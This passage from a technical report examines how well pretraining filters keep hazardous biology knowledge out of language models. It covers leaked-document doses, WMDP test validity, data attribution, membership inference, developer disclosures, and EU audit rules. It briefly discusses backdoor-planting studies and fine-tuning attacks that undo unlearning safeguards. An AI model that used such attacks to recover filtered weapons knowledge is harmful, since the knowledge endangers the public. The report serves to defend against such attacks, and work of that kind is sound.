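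| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

After document filtering alone, the dose stayed at around 100,000 tokens, or about one book, while the models and their training text both grew about ninefold. As a share of the pretraining text, it fell from roughly 0.006 to 0.0005 per cent. This pattern resembles the result with planted triggers. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times at the smallest size to 20 times at the largest, but even then its dose was only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text.

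DETER may also offer some protection against leaked documents. In a model with 113 million weights, the suppression steps made medical knowledge harder to acquire even when no medical text had been filtered out, though combining suppression with filtering worked much better. Glarou and Jaggi warn that a document the classifier misses stays in ordinary training and is left out of the suppression steps. Suppression can counteract it only if the effect spreads from the documents the classifier did find. When the classifier wrongly flags a document as medical, the model loses it as training text and may also learn to predict it badly.

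The doses vary widely between studies. After Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from Wikipedia, their model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to return to the unfiltered level. This is about 850 times the dose for the largest model in the table, although Shilov and colleagues' model was smaller. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science raised the dose to 92 million tokens, the same as for their reserved-weights method, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

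The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi filtered educational web pages but tested on research papers. A model can lower its loss on papers by adapting to their style, abbreviations and layout without learning much medicine, so 100,000 tokens may be enough to match the loss of an unfiltered model trained mostly on web pages. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on encyclopedia articles, so their model had less to gain from adapting to a new style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, which a model can't answer by adapting to the style of the papers. The amount of text needed to match an unfiltered model's loss is therefore a poor guide to how much would teach a dangerous skill.

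### Why text added later differs from text that leaked

For several reasons, a model might learn a different amount from the same hazardous text depending on when in training the text appears, so a fine-tuning result may not directly measure how much leaked text is tolerable.

Fine-tuning may teach a capability more effectively than leaked pretraining data because an attacker can choose the text. WMDP's forget set, for example, includes the papers the test questions were drawn from. Leaked data is whatever the filter missed, such as abstracts, popular accounts, pages in other languages and single paragraphs, and much of it may lack the details needed to answer test questions. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training can make the model forget what it learned.

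Leaked text may have an advantage over fine-tuning data because it can influence more training steps. Fine-tuning on hazardous papers fills every batch with them but lasts only 10,000 steps. In pretraining, 20,000 leaked documents would be scattered among harmless ones and could influence up to 20,000 steps, although each would have only a small effect on its step. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor took more planted documents when many of them shared a batch, and they suspect that a model has to learn a backdoor over a certain number of successive steps. If the same is true of knowledge, a scattered document may teach more than one that shares a batch with others like it.

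Text that leaks early in pretraining could also do more harm than the same text added later, such as in fine-tuning. If a leaked document introduces a technique, the model may learn more from later, permitted documents about the same organisms or equipment. In fine-tuning, the model sees the technique only after it has trained on those documents. Nobody has shown how large this effect is.

Fine-tuning settings can also make a dose of data seem to teach less than it could. One such setting is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002. Rathi and Radford tried a range of rates for each of their smaller filtered models and chose whichever restored medical knowledge fastest. The chosen rates were between 0.0003 and 0.001, 15 to 50 times the rate O'Brien and colleagues used. The best rate depends on the model, so this doesn't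 show that O'Brien and colleagues chose badly, and they say they tuned their attacks to be as strong as they could. They also acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more, so the 305 million tokens that their models resisted are not guaranteed to be a safe amount, even for fine-tuning.

A more direct test would combine the designs of Hubble and of Souly and colleagues. Researchers could invent a harmless fictional technique with a dozen steps, write documents that each describe a few of them, and scatter 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these documents through pretraining corpora of different sizes. Because the technique exists nowhere else, the model could learn it only from those documents. The researchers could then ask the model to explain the whole procedure, which takes more understanding than repeating a sentence or reacting to a trigger. They could also fine-tune an otherwise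 identical model on the same documents and count how many it needs to reach the same score. The ratio between the pretraining and fine-tuning counts could then be used to convert a fine-tuning result into a limit on leaked documents, at least for models of the size tested.

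## Testing the trained model as a check on the filter

A developer can also judge a filter by testing the model trained on the filtered data. If the model can't answer questions about the filtered subject, the filter may have removed enough, regardless of its recall. But a model can fail such questions for reasons unrelated to the filter, and it can get some of them right without knowing the subject.

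### Why the test needs two models

Suppose a model trained on filtered text scores 27 per cent on a test with four options per question, where random guessing averages 25. The filter may have worked, or the model may be too small to learn the subject from any corpus. To find out, the developer trains a second model of the same design on the same amount of unfiltered text. If that model scores 45 per cent, the filter probably made the difference. If it scores 28, the developer learns almost nothing about the filter from the test.

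In small experiments, the unfiltered model often scores too low to show whether filtering had any effect. Rathi and Radford ran into this when they tried question tests on models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights. Their 1.8-billion-weight models also did poorly when trained on ordinary web pages, which is one reason they used educational pages. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored too low to drop much. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, then spent the rest of their compute on filtered versions.

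The developer also has to compare the two models on harmless subjects, because a filtered model that does worse on everything may just be weaker overall. Both models should be trained on the same amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models were trained on a little of their text twice.

For a very large model, a second training run may cost too much. The developer can instead train a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of several smaller sizes and check whether the gap between them grows with size. These pairs test the filter but not the large model, which may learn from leaked documents that a small model can't use.

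### Scores with and without the filter

O'Brien and colleagues tested biology knowledge in two formats, each using a different selection of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions. In the first, the model sees a question with its four options and picks a letter. For this format, they kept the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone.

In the second format, called cloze, the model never sees the options together. The software separately measures how probable the model finds each option after the question, adjusts for length and picks the most probable. This doesn't work for questions with options such as "both A and C", so the researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to find unsuitable questions and removed 197, which left 1,076.

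They trained one model without a filter and four with filters that differed in where the classifier followed the blocklist:

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Options shown | Options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
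| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent in both biology columns. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and text comprehension. On these, the filtered models scored between half a point below the unfiltered model and two points above it. Filtering biology shouldn't improve those abilities, so the gains are probably noise. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, one filtered model beat the unfiltered one by seven points.

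The two biology formats give very different impressions of the strictest filter, the blocklist alone in both stages. With the options hidden, the filter removed the entire above-chance score. With the options shown, it removed 42 per cent of it:

(42.97 − 35.37) / (42.97 − 25) = 7.60 / 17.97 ≈ 0.42

### Whether 35 per cent means leaked knowledge

A score of 35 per cent on 868 questions is too far above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing to be luck. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have to know about 120 of them. It could have learned those answers from leaked documents or from permitted biology text, and it may also be better than random at guessing.

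WMDP-Bio's questions make guessing easy. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full test, compared with 53 per cent for the unfiltered model. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar flaw in WMDP's computer security questions. An attack on a model that had undergone unlearning raised its accuracy on 21 of the 28 questions examined. The correct answer was the longest in 11 of those 21 questions, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is very small, but it suggests that some of the apparently recovered knowledge was better guessing.

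To find questions that could be answered from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67 per cent, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 per cent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 per cent. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right. Independent random guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions.

Models can still guess some of the questions that remain after cleaning. The published figures imply that Llama 3.3 answered 291 of the remaining 868 correctly from the options alone, or 33.5 per cent. The other two models got 28.7 and 26.8 per cent. These scores are biased downwards, because the researchers had removed only questions that all three models got right. A filtered model that scores 35 per cent when shown the question is therefore not far above what a model can score without seeing it.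 The paper gives no options-only scores for the filtered models, which would be the most direct check.

But a model can answer from the options alone without exploiting a flaw. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question is about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that reasoning models use both approaches. *BenchMarker* therefore asks models to reconstruct the missing question, and counts a shortcut only when they pick the right answer but reconstruct the wrong question. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that could be answered from the options by either approach.

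Cleaning the question set may have removed questions that required knowledge. On the 405 removed questions, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 73 per cent and the one trained on strictly filtered data scored 49, a drop of 24 points, compared with about 8 on the cleaned set. If guessing tricks had been enough to answer those questions, filtering out biology papers should have barely affected the scores.

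The hidden-options format gives stronger evidence that the 35 per cent isn't mostly leaked knowledge. The format is harder for every model and may simply detect knowledge poorly, so the filtered model's score has to be compared with those of other models. O'Brien and colleagues tested six other open models as well as their own unfiltered one, and these kept between 41 and 68 per cent of their above-chance scores when the options were hidden. If the strictly filtered model had the same sort of knowledge, it should have scored about 29 to 32 per cent. It scored 24.44 per cent, give or take 2.6 points. The comparison is rough because the two formats use different questions, but the filtered model's remaining ability seems to depend on seeing the options.

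Two of their other experiments suggest the same thing. In one, they attacked the filtered models by altering the models' internal signals, which raised scores when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden. In the other, they trained filtered models on papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be false. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but scores often went up. If the rewriting worked, the false papers couldn't have taught correct facts, so the researchers suspect the models became familiar enough with biology terms to make better guesses.

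Some of the remaining score may come from knowledge that the filter was never meant to remove. According to *SHRED* (2026), a substantial fraction of WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the papers supplied with the test. A model could answer these questions from text that the filter correctly kept. For 92.9 per cent of the biology questions, at least one long word from the correct answer appeared somewhere in the papers, but many of these matches were coincidences.

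O'Brien and colleagues also ruled out unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests as the reason for the low scores. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten.

The scoring method can affect a test's result as much as the questions do. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compared scoring a model on the answer letter it gives the highest probability with scoring it on the option whose full text it gives the highest probability. Fine-tuning aimed at the letter brought a model's score back to where it was before unlearning, but the same attack aimed at the text did not. A developer who publishes only one of these scores could make the same model look ignorant or knowledgeable,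 depending on which one.

### What four similar scores show about recall

The four filtered models scored between 29.90 and 30.97 per cent, averaged over both formats, compared with 39.66 for the unfiltered one. In the annealing data, the strictest of these filters removed nearly twice as many documents as the one that added a classifier. These scores do not establish that all four filters had high recall, or that the classifier let almost nothing through.

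The scores support only the weaker conclusion that any extra text the classifier returned to the corpus didn't teach a 6.9-billion-weight model enough to change its score noticeably. The number of leaked documents could still have differed several times over, as in the earlier million-document example, where adding a classifier raised it from 20 to 118.

The tests are also too imprecise to rank the filters. The choice of questions alone gives each score a margin of error of about three points, and the researchers trained only one model per filter. When the test showed the answer options, the strictest filter did slightly worse than a looser one. The paper also gives the unfiltered model's score on the cleaned questions as 42.97, 43.20 and 43.55 per cent in different places.

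With the options hidden, the scores also can't fall much further, because they are already at chance. The true accuracy of the model trained with the strictest filter could be as high as 27 per cent. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, that model could know about 29 of the 1,076 answers, while the unfiltered model knows about 163. The filtered model could therefore know up to about a sixth as much as the unfiltered one without the test showing it.

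All four filters used the same blocklist, so hazardous documents with fewer than two blocklisted terms got through all of them. Comparing the four filtered models therefore can't show how many of these documents there were. The comparison with the unfiltered model shows only that the filtered models learned little of what WMDP-Bio covers from these documents.

### Tracing what the model knows back to documents

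When a filtered model has learned something it shouldn't have, the developer can try to find the source documents. The simplest way is to search the retained corpus for the wording of the question or answer. This can miss copies with different formatting, as *Gaperon*'s developers found.

Data attribution, which *Bergson* is built for, instead estimates each document's influence on the model's answer. The most accurate methods follow the whole training run backwards to calculate how the answer would have changed if a document had counted for slightly less. Others use only the finished model and look for documents that would push its weights in the same direction as training on the answer would. In *DATE-LM* (2025), attribution consistently found more of the documents behind a fact than searches by word or by meaning. Retraining models without the documents it found also changed their factual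 predictions the most.

The methods differ greatly in accuracy. *Bergson*'s developers tested four of them on GPT-2 by retraining the model 400 times and measuring how well each method's predictions matched the actual results. A correlation of 1 would be perfect:

| Method | What it needs | Correlation with actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The entire training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several saved versions of the model from training | 0.39 |
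| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed data | 0.18 |

The developers recommend the most accurate method for filtering biosecurity text, but say that TrackStar, the least accurate method in the table, scales best to large datasets. An auditor searching hundreds of millions of documents may therefore have to use TrackStar. The test also used a small, fine-tuned model, and attribution in pretraining could be harder.

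Repetition is another difficulty, because most methods assume that the effect of removing several documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. If 20 leaked documents all state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each could get a score near zero even though together they taught the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) measured this kind of problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts, each stated in several documents and surrounded by distracting ones. A refinement that isolates localised scores raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points over the standard versions.

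Attribution can identify text that may have caused a behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the text did. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for the text behind broadly harmful behaviour in models and describes its results as correlational. The models' training data was secret, so the researchers searched an open corpus instead and could identify only the kind of text that might have been responsible. They say the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during training, which was beyond their budget.

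For a filter audit, an expert would also have to read the highest-scoring documents, because some will be ordinary biology that the filter was right to keep. A leaked document could then supply new blocklist terms or training examples for the classifier. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of a real pretraining corpus. *Bergson*'s biosecurity experiment is the closest, but it traced answers to text that its developers had fine-tuned the model on. The method is also of little use when a model already scores at chance, because it needs answers to trace.

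### Testing whether the model has seen a passage

An outside auditor without access to the corpus might try to detect leaked documents from the model alone. A membership inference attack estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. As with loss-based filtering, a low loss isn't enough by itself. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain that the strongest attacks train many reference models, which takes a lot of compute. Weaker attacks don't need these models, but their success can be close to arbitrary. Hayes and colleagues scaled one of the strongest attacks to models of up to a billion weights, which are far smaller than commercial models.

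*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, concludes that these attacks work much better on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. A single document has little effect in a huge corpus. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that near-copies make it unclear what counts as being in the corpus. A text that was never in the corpus may overlap heavily with one that was, while a paraphrase may contain the same information without matching the original. If a web page in the corpus paraphrased a hazardous paper, a test for the paper could correctly come back negative even though the model had learned its contents.

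According to the survey, research is moving towards testing whole collections. If each document's score is shifted by only a tenth of the standard deviation across documents, one document reveals almost nothing, but the average shift over 1,000 independent documents is about three times the standard error. An auditor might therefore detect that a journal's archive skipped the filter without being able to identify any particular article that got through.

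A developer who has trained one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data can also compare their loss on hazardous text that neither has seen. Suppose filtering raises the loss by about 0.4 on papers about each of nine techniques but by only 0.03 on papers about a tenth. The filter may have missed documents on the tenth technique, permitted text may cover it well, or the unfiltered model may have learned little about it.

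The choice of text affects this comparison. Rathi and Radford used medical and biology papers, with papers on unrelated subjects as a control. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove misplaced documents, then removed individual tokens unrelated to the subject so that ordinary words wouldn't hide a difference on medical ones. An auditor of a weapons filter would need to take the same care, and preferably use text in several formats, because a model may predict a paper well from its style.

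### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but a user can still paste a hazardous document into the prompt, or the model can find one with a search tool. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in WMDP's forget set. They told Claude to make the questions hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract, and not to make the correct answer the longest.

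The models answered the questions once without the abstracts (closed-book) and once with them (open-book). In the open-book test, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Models that had undergone circuit breaking often failed even though the abstracts contained the answers. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protected against both closed-book and open-book use, though not against the attack that added fine-tuning.

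The open-book result shows that the filtered models could read a technical abstract and answer a multiple-choice question about it, so their low closed-book scores weren't caused by a general inability to handle such questions. It doesn't show that they could use a long laboratory protocol, which takes much more than finding an answer in a paragraph.

O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in a filtered model's reliance on supplied text for a company that keeps its model's weights private, since the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. With an open-weight model, anyone can supply the papers. A developer who plans to release a model with a search tool should therefore test it with the tool switched on, because a closed-book test leaves out the search tool that people will be using.

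## What developers record and publish about their filters

High recall helps only if the filter ran on all of the model's training data, and a large model's data comes from many separate sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the sources for its flagship model: Common Crawl and other public datasets, pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, text generated by other models, and examples made by hired professionals. Together they contain more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video.

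### One unfiltered stream

Each of these streams can bypass a filter differently. Licensed journal archives may never pass through the software that cleans web pages. OpenAI's image data includes pictures of text, which a blocklist can't screen unless somebody first extracts the words. A user might paste a hazardous paper into a chat that later becomes training data. OpenAI's crawl ended around May 2026, but its newest training data dates from as late as August, so a filter run once, after the crawl, would have missed any data added later.

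Synthetic data can also put hazardous facts back into a filtered corpus if the model that wrote it was trained without a filter. OpenAI produced synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as well as specialised internal and third-party models. A developer who trains on such data has to filter it or know what the models that wrote it were trained on.

The overall recall is an average over the streams, weighted by how many hazardous documents each one contains:

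overall recall = Σ *h*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *h*ᵢ

Here *h*ᵢ is the number of hazardous documents in stream *i* and *r*ᵢ is the filter's recall on it, which is zero if the filter never ran. Suppose a developer filters three streams with 99 per cent recall and forgets a fourth:

| Stream | Documents | Hazardous | Recall | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1,000 million | 1,000,000 | 99% | 10,000 |
| Annealing text | 50 million | 500,000 | 99% | 5,000 |
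| Synthetic text | 100 million | 100,000 | 99% | 1,000 |
| Licensed journals | 10 million | 200,000 | 0% | 200,000 |
| Total | 1,160 million | 1,800,000 | 88% | 216,000 |

The journals make up less than 1 per cent of the documents but 93 per cent of the leak. Running the existing filter on them would reduce the total to 18,000, whereas raising recall to 99.9 per cent on the other three streams would reduce it only to 201,600.

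### What a log would prove

A developer can guard against this by logging, for each stream, how many documents and tokens went in, how many each step removed and how many came out. The log would also record the exact version of the filter, including the blocklist, the classifier's weights and the threshold, and list every file that the training software read. It is then simple to check that the number of documents that went in equals the number removed plus the number that came out, and that the filter produced every file used in training.

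Exact hashes, like the ones LAION kept for its pictures, make the log harder to alter afterwards. If the developer hashes the filter and each output file, matching hashes at training time show that the model trained on those exact files. An auditor can check the log by rerunning the recorded filter on the originals of randomly chosen files. If the developer had skipped the filter on 5 per cent of the files, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Classifier scores can differ slightly between chips, so a few documents near the threshold will probably come out differently.

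A log like this doesn't measure recall, and a complete one is compatible with a bad filter that ran everywhere.

Publishing the counts takes little extra work. *FLUX* (2026) reports them for the steps that cleaned 10,000 archive files, containing 424.9 billion tokens, from a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. Language identification removed 81 per cent of the tokens. A rule against very short pages removed 9 million documents but only 0.11 per cent of the tokens. Before deduplication, 8.84 per cent of the tokens remained. These are quality filters, but developers could make the same kind of table for a hazard filter.

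Published counts also let readers find mistakes. The *FLUX* table lists 16.75 million tokens removed by a list of blocked domains as 0.26 per cent of the total, but they are 0.004 per cent of the 424.9 billion total. The percentages for the web-address filters seem to be based on a total of about 6.5 billion. The discrepancy hardly matters here, but a similar one in a hazard filter's log might mean that the filter had run on only part of the data.

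### What developers have disclosed

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues observed that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, citing documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote that none of these developers had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed, or how they evaluated the result.

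OpenAI has disclosed the most about gpt-oss, its open-weight models from 2025. It states that it filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI describes filtering with safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service for screening text. It also says that most of its effective safeguards come after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with nuanced harms that depend on context. Relying on later safeguards makes sense for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but anyone who downloads gpt-oss can fine-tune them away, so its safety depends much more on the same filters.

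The filter may also have been out of date. GPT-4o's pretraining data ended in October 2023 and gpt-oss's knowledge runs to June 2024, so unless OpenAI updated the filter, it was older than some of the text it screened.

According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. If OpenAI chose the documents at random, a fact that appeared in only one document had a 50% chance of being removed, while a fact that appeared in ten had about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰). Halving a dataset this way therefore mostly removes rare facts, and it removes harmless biology at the same rate.

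OpenAI's 2026 documents are vaguer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" and safety classifiers. For GPT-6 Astra, it says it filtered the text "for quality and safety", but gives no counts or recall and doesn't mention CBRN. The Astra entries for public datasets and crawled pages mention safety filtering, but those for private datasets, user conversations and synthetic text don't. The general description of the text includes synthetic and partner data, so OpenAI may well have filtered everything, but readers can't confirm this for each source. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, so it evidently treats the choice of text as a safety measure.

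*Gemma* (2024) reports that Google used heuristics and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content", a phrase that covers two very different kinds of text. Google also gave high-quality data more weight towards the end of training, when a gap in a hazard filter would probably matter most.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal data but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models. Beam therefore probably had no dedicated filter for weapons knowledge.

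Anthropic's best-documented filter comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who describe their classifiers, their threshold and the effect on the trained models. They answer much of what O'Brien and colleagues asked, but they don't state how much text the filter removed, or that any released Claude model used it.

Academic papers show that a fuller disclosure can be short. Glarou and Jaggi explain in a few sentences that their medical filter removed 99 per cent of medical documents in the test split at a precision of 45 per cent, and that the threshold with the best F1 would have let 15 per cent of them through. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus, reports two thresholds for its classifiers of hateful and sexual text, one that removed 5.5 to 7.3 per cent of the content and one that removed 29.1 to 34.9 per cent. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered data generally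 did better, so the developers had a reason beyond safety to publish the comparison.

The table compares what these developers report in their descriptions of their filters:

| Developer | Target and method | Share removed | Recall | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Harmful text, especially biosecurity; GPT-4o's CBRN filters | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Quality and safety"; no specific hazard | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
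| Google, *Gemma* | Harmful or low-quality text; heuristics and classifiers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Beam, *Beam Model Technical Report* | Sexual content and personal data; automated filters | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues | CBRN text; fine-tuned classifier | Not stated | Only F1 (0.94), on synthetic text | Its own researchers |
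| O'Brien and colleagues, strictest filter | Biology related to weapons; blocklist | 8.42% of pretraining and 9.36% of annealing documents | 98.2% on their test set | Its own researchers |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, as a proxy domain; classifier | 20% of tokens | 99% on their test split | Its own researchers |

The 2025 complaint therefore still applies to the 2026 documents from OpenAI and Beam's developers. The figures come from researchers who built filters to study them, and even they checked their own work.

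### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including openly released ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format. The summary must cover each kind of source used at every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Text that a model only reads while answering, such as search results, is exempt unless the developer also trains the model on it.

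The form reveals little about hazard filters, because the Commission designed it mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data. It asks for the size of the data after processing, in one of three broad ranges, so nobody can work out how much a filter removed. Its only question about removing harmful material concerns content that is illegal in the EU, such as child abuse images, terrorist material and pirated works, which excludes a lawfully published paper on a dangerous virus. The Commission also deliberately lets developers keep their exact curation methods confidential. OpenAI answered the question about illegal content by listing measures that "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers.

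The form asks for the names of the top 10 per cent of crawled domains by amount of content, which could help an auditor. Dodge and colleagues found patents and military websites in C4 with a similar count. Instead of domain names, OpenAI gave categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories".

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades these summaries, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz published in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also lists 46 models, including gpt-oss, that appear to need a summary but for which the lab found none. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all received C or C+ for transparency, while Pleias, a small open developer, got A+ for one summary. Even an A+ summary needn't mention a hazard filter,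 because the form doesn't cover lawful but hazardous text.

The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has been able to act on missing or inadequate summaries since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Office checks that developers have filled in the form properly but does not check whether particular content was in the training data.

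Developers of the most advanced models can also sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a report that describes the model's training data in general terms, all its safety measures and their limitations. The code's list of example measures begins with filtering training data, though it illustrates this with data that might teach bad behaviour, not dangerous knowledge. The measures must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. A developer who relied on a filter for an open-weight model would therefore have to explain why the filter is enough.

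The code sets stricter requirements for tests of the model than for data. Signatories must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The code has no comparable requirement for the documents that a filter removed or kept. Outside evaluators also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. A developer can leave refusal training out of that version, but a pretraining filter can't be turned off after training. To test a model without the filter, evaluators would need a second model trained on unfiltered text, which may not exist.

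The AI Office could still ask for more. The Commission's enforcement powers include requesting information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A request for information could presumably cover a filter's log.

### Auditing without releasing dangerous text

As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", which presumably means the documents that the filter removed. Outsiders could recreate that set from the published corpus and filtering code. Withholding the removed documents works much better for a company with a private corpus, but it also leaves outsiders unable to check the filtering.

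Researchers have to apply for access to WMDP's forget set, a middle course between publishing it and withholding it. That set consists of published papers, though. A company couldn't give licensed archives or users' conversations to everyone who registers, regardless of how hazardous the text is.

Developers could publish some of the removed text, specifically borderline documents that experts have judged harmless. If experts read 400 random flagged documents and found 360 harmless, the developer could publish those 360 in full and report only the number of the remaining 40. Outsiders could then see what the filter wrongly removes, and researchers would get hard test cases for their own filters. The published documents would also reveal roughly where the filter's boundary lies, which could help someone get text past the filter. Like any sample of flagged documents, the sample provides evidence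 only of the filter's precision.

For recall, outside experts have to label a random sample of the retained corpus, and the developer must not be able to choose the sample. Hashes can ensure this:

1. The developer hashes every retained document, combines the hashes into a single one and publishes it.
2. The auditor then draws random document numbers.
3. The developer hands over those documents, with proof that they belong to the corpus it committed to.
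4. Outside experts label them, mixed with some flagged documents, without seeing the filter's scores.

If the developer combines the hashes in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on (a structure called a Merkle tree), the proof for one document in a corpus of 410 million needs only about 29 hashes. The developer shouldn't publish the full list of hashes, because anyone could then hash a known web page and see whether the filter had kept it. An auditor may need to label tens of thousands of documents, and the developer would probably still want to check each one for personal data or trade secrets before sharing it.

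This procedure can't show that the list is complete. A developer who forgot the licensed journals when filtering might forget them again when hashing, and the sample would contain none of them. To find that gap, an auditor has to compare the list with the record of what the training software read, which means working inside the developer's systems. Of the three options, this secured access costs the most and exposes the most commercial information, but it is the only one that checks coverage. An auditor with this access could also sample the retained text and read removed documents on the developer's machines, taking away only counts.

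The developer would still control the machines, so the terms of access matter. The terms that the *Code of Practice for GPAI* sets for outside model evaluators would also suit data auditors. Evaluators may work on the developer's premises or hardware. Developers that sign the code may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, and may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk.
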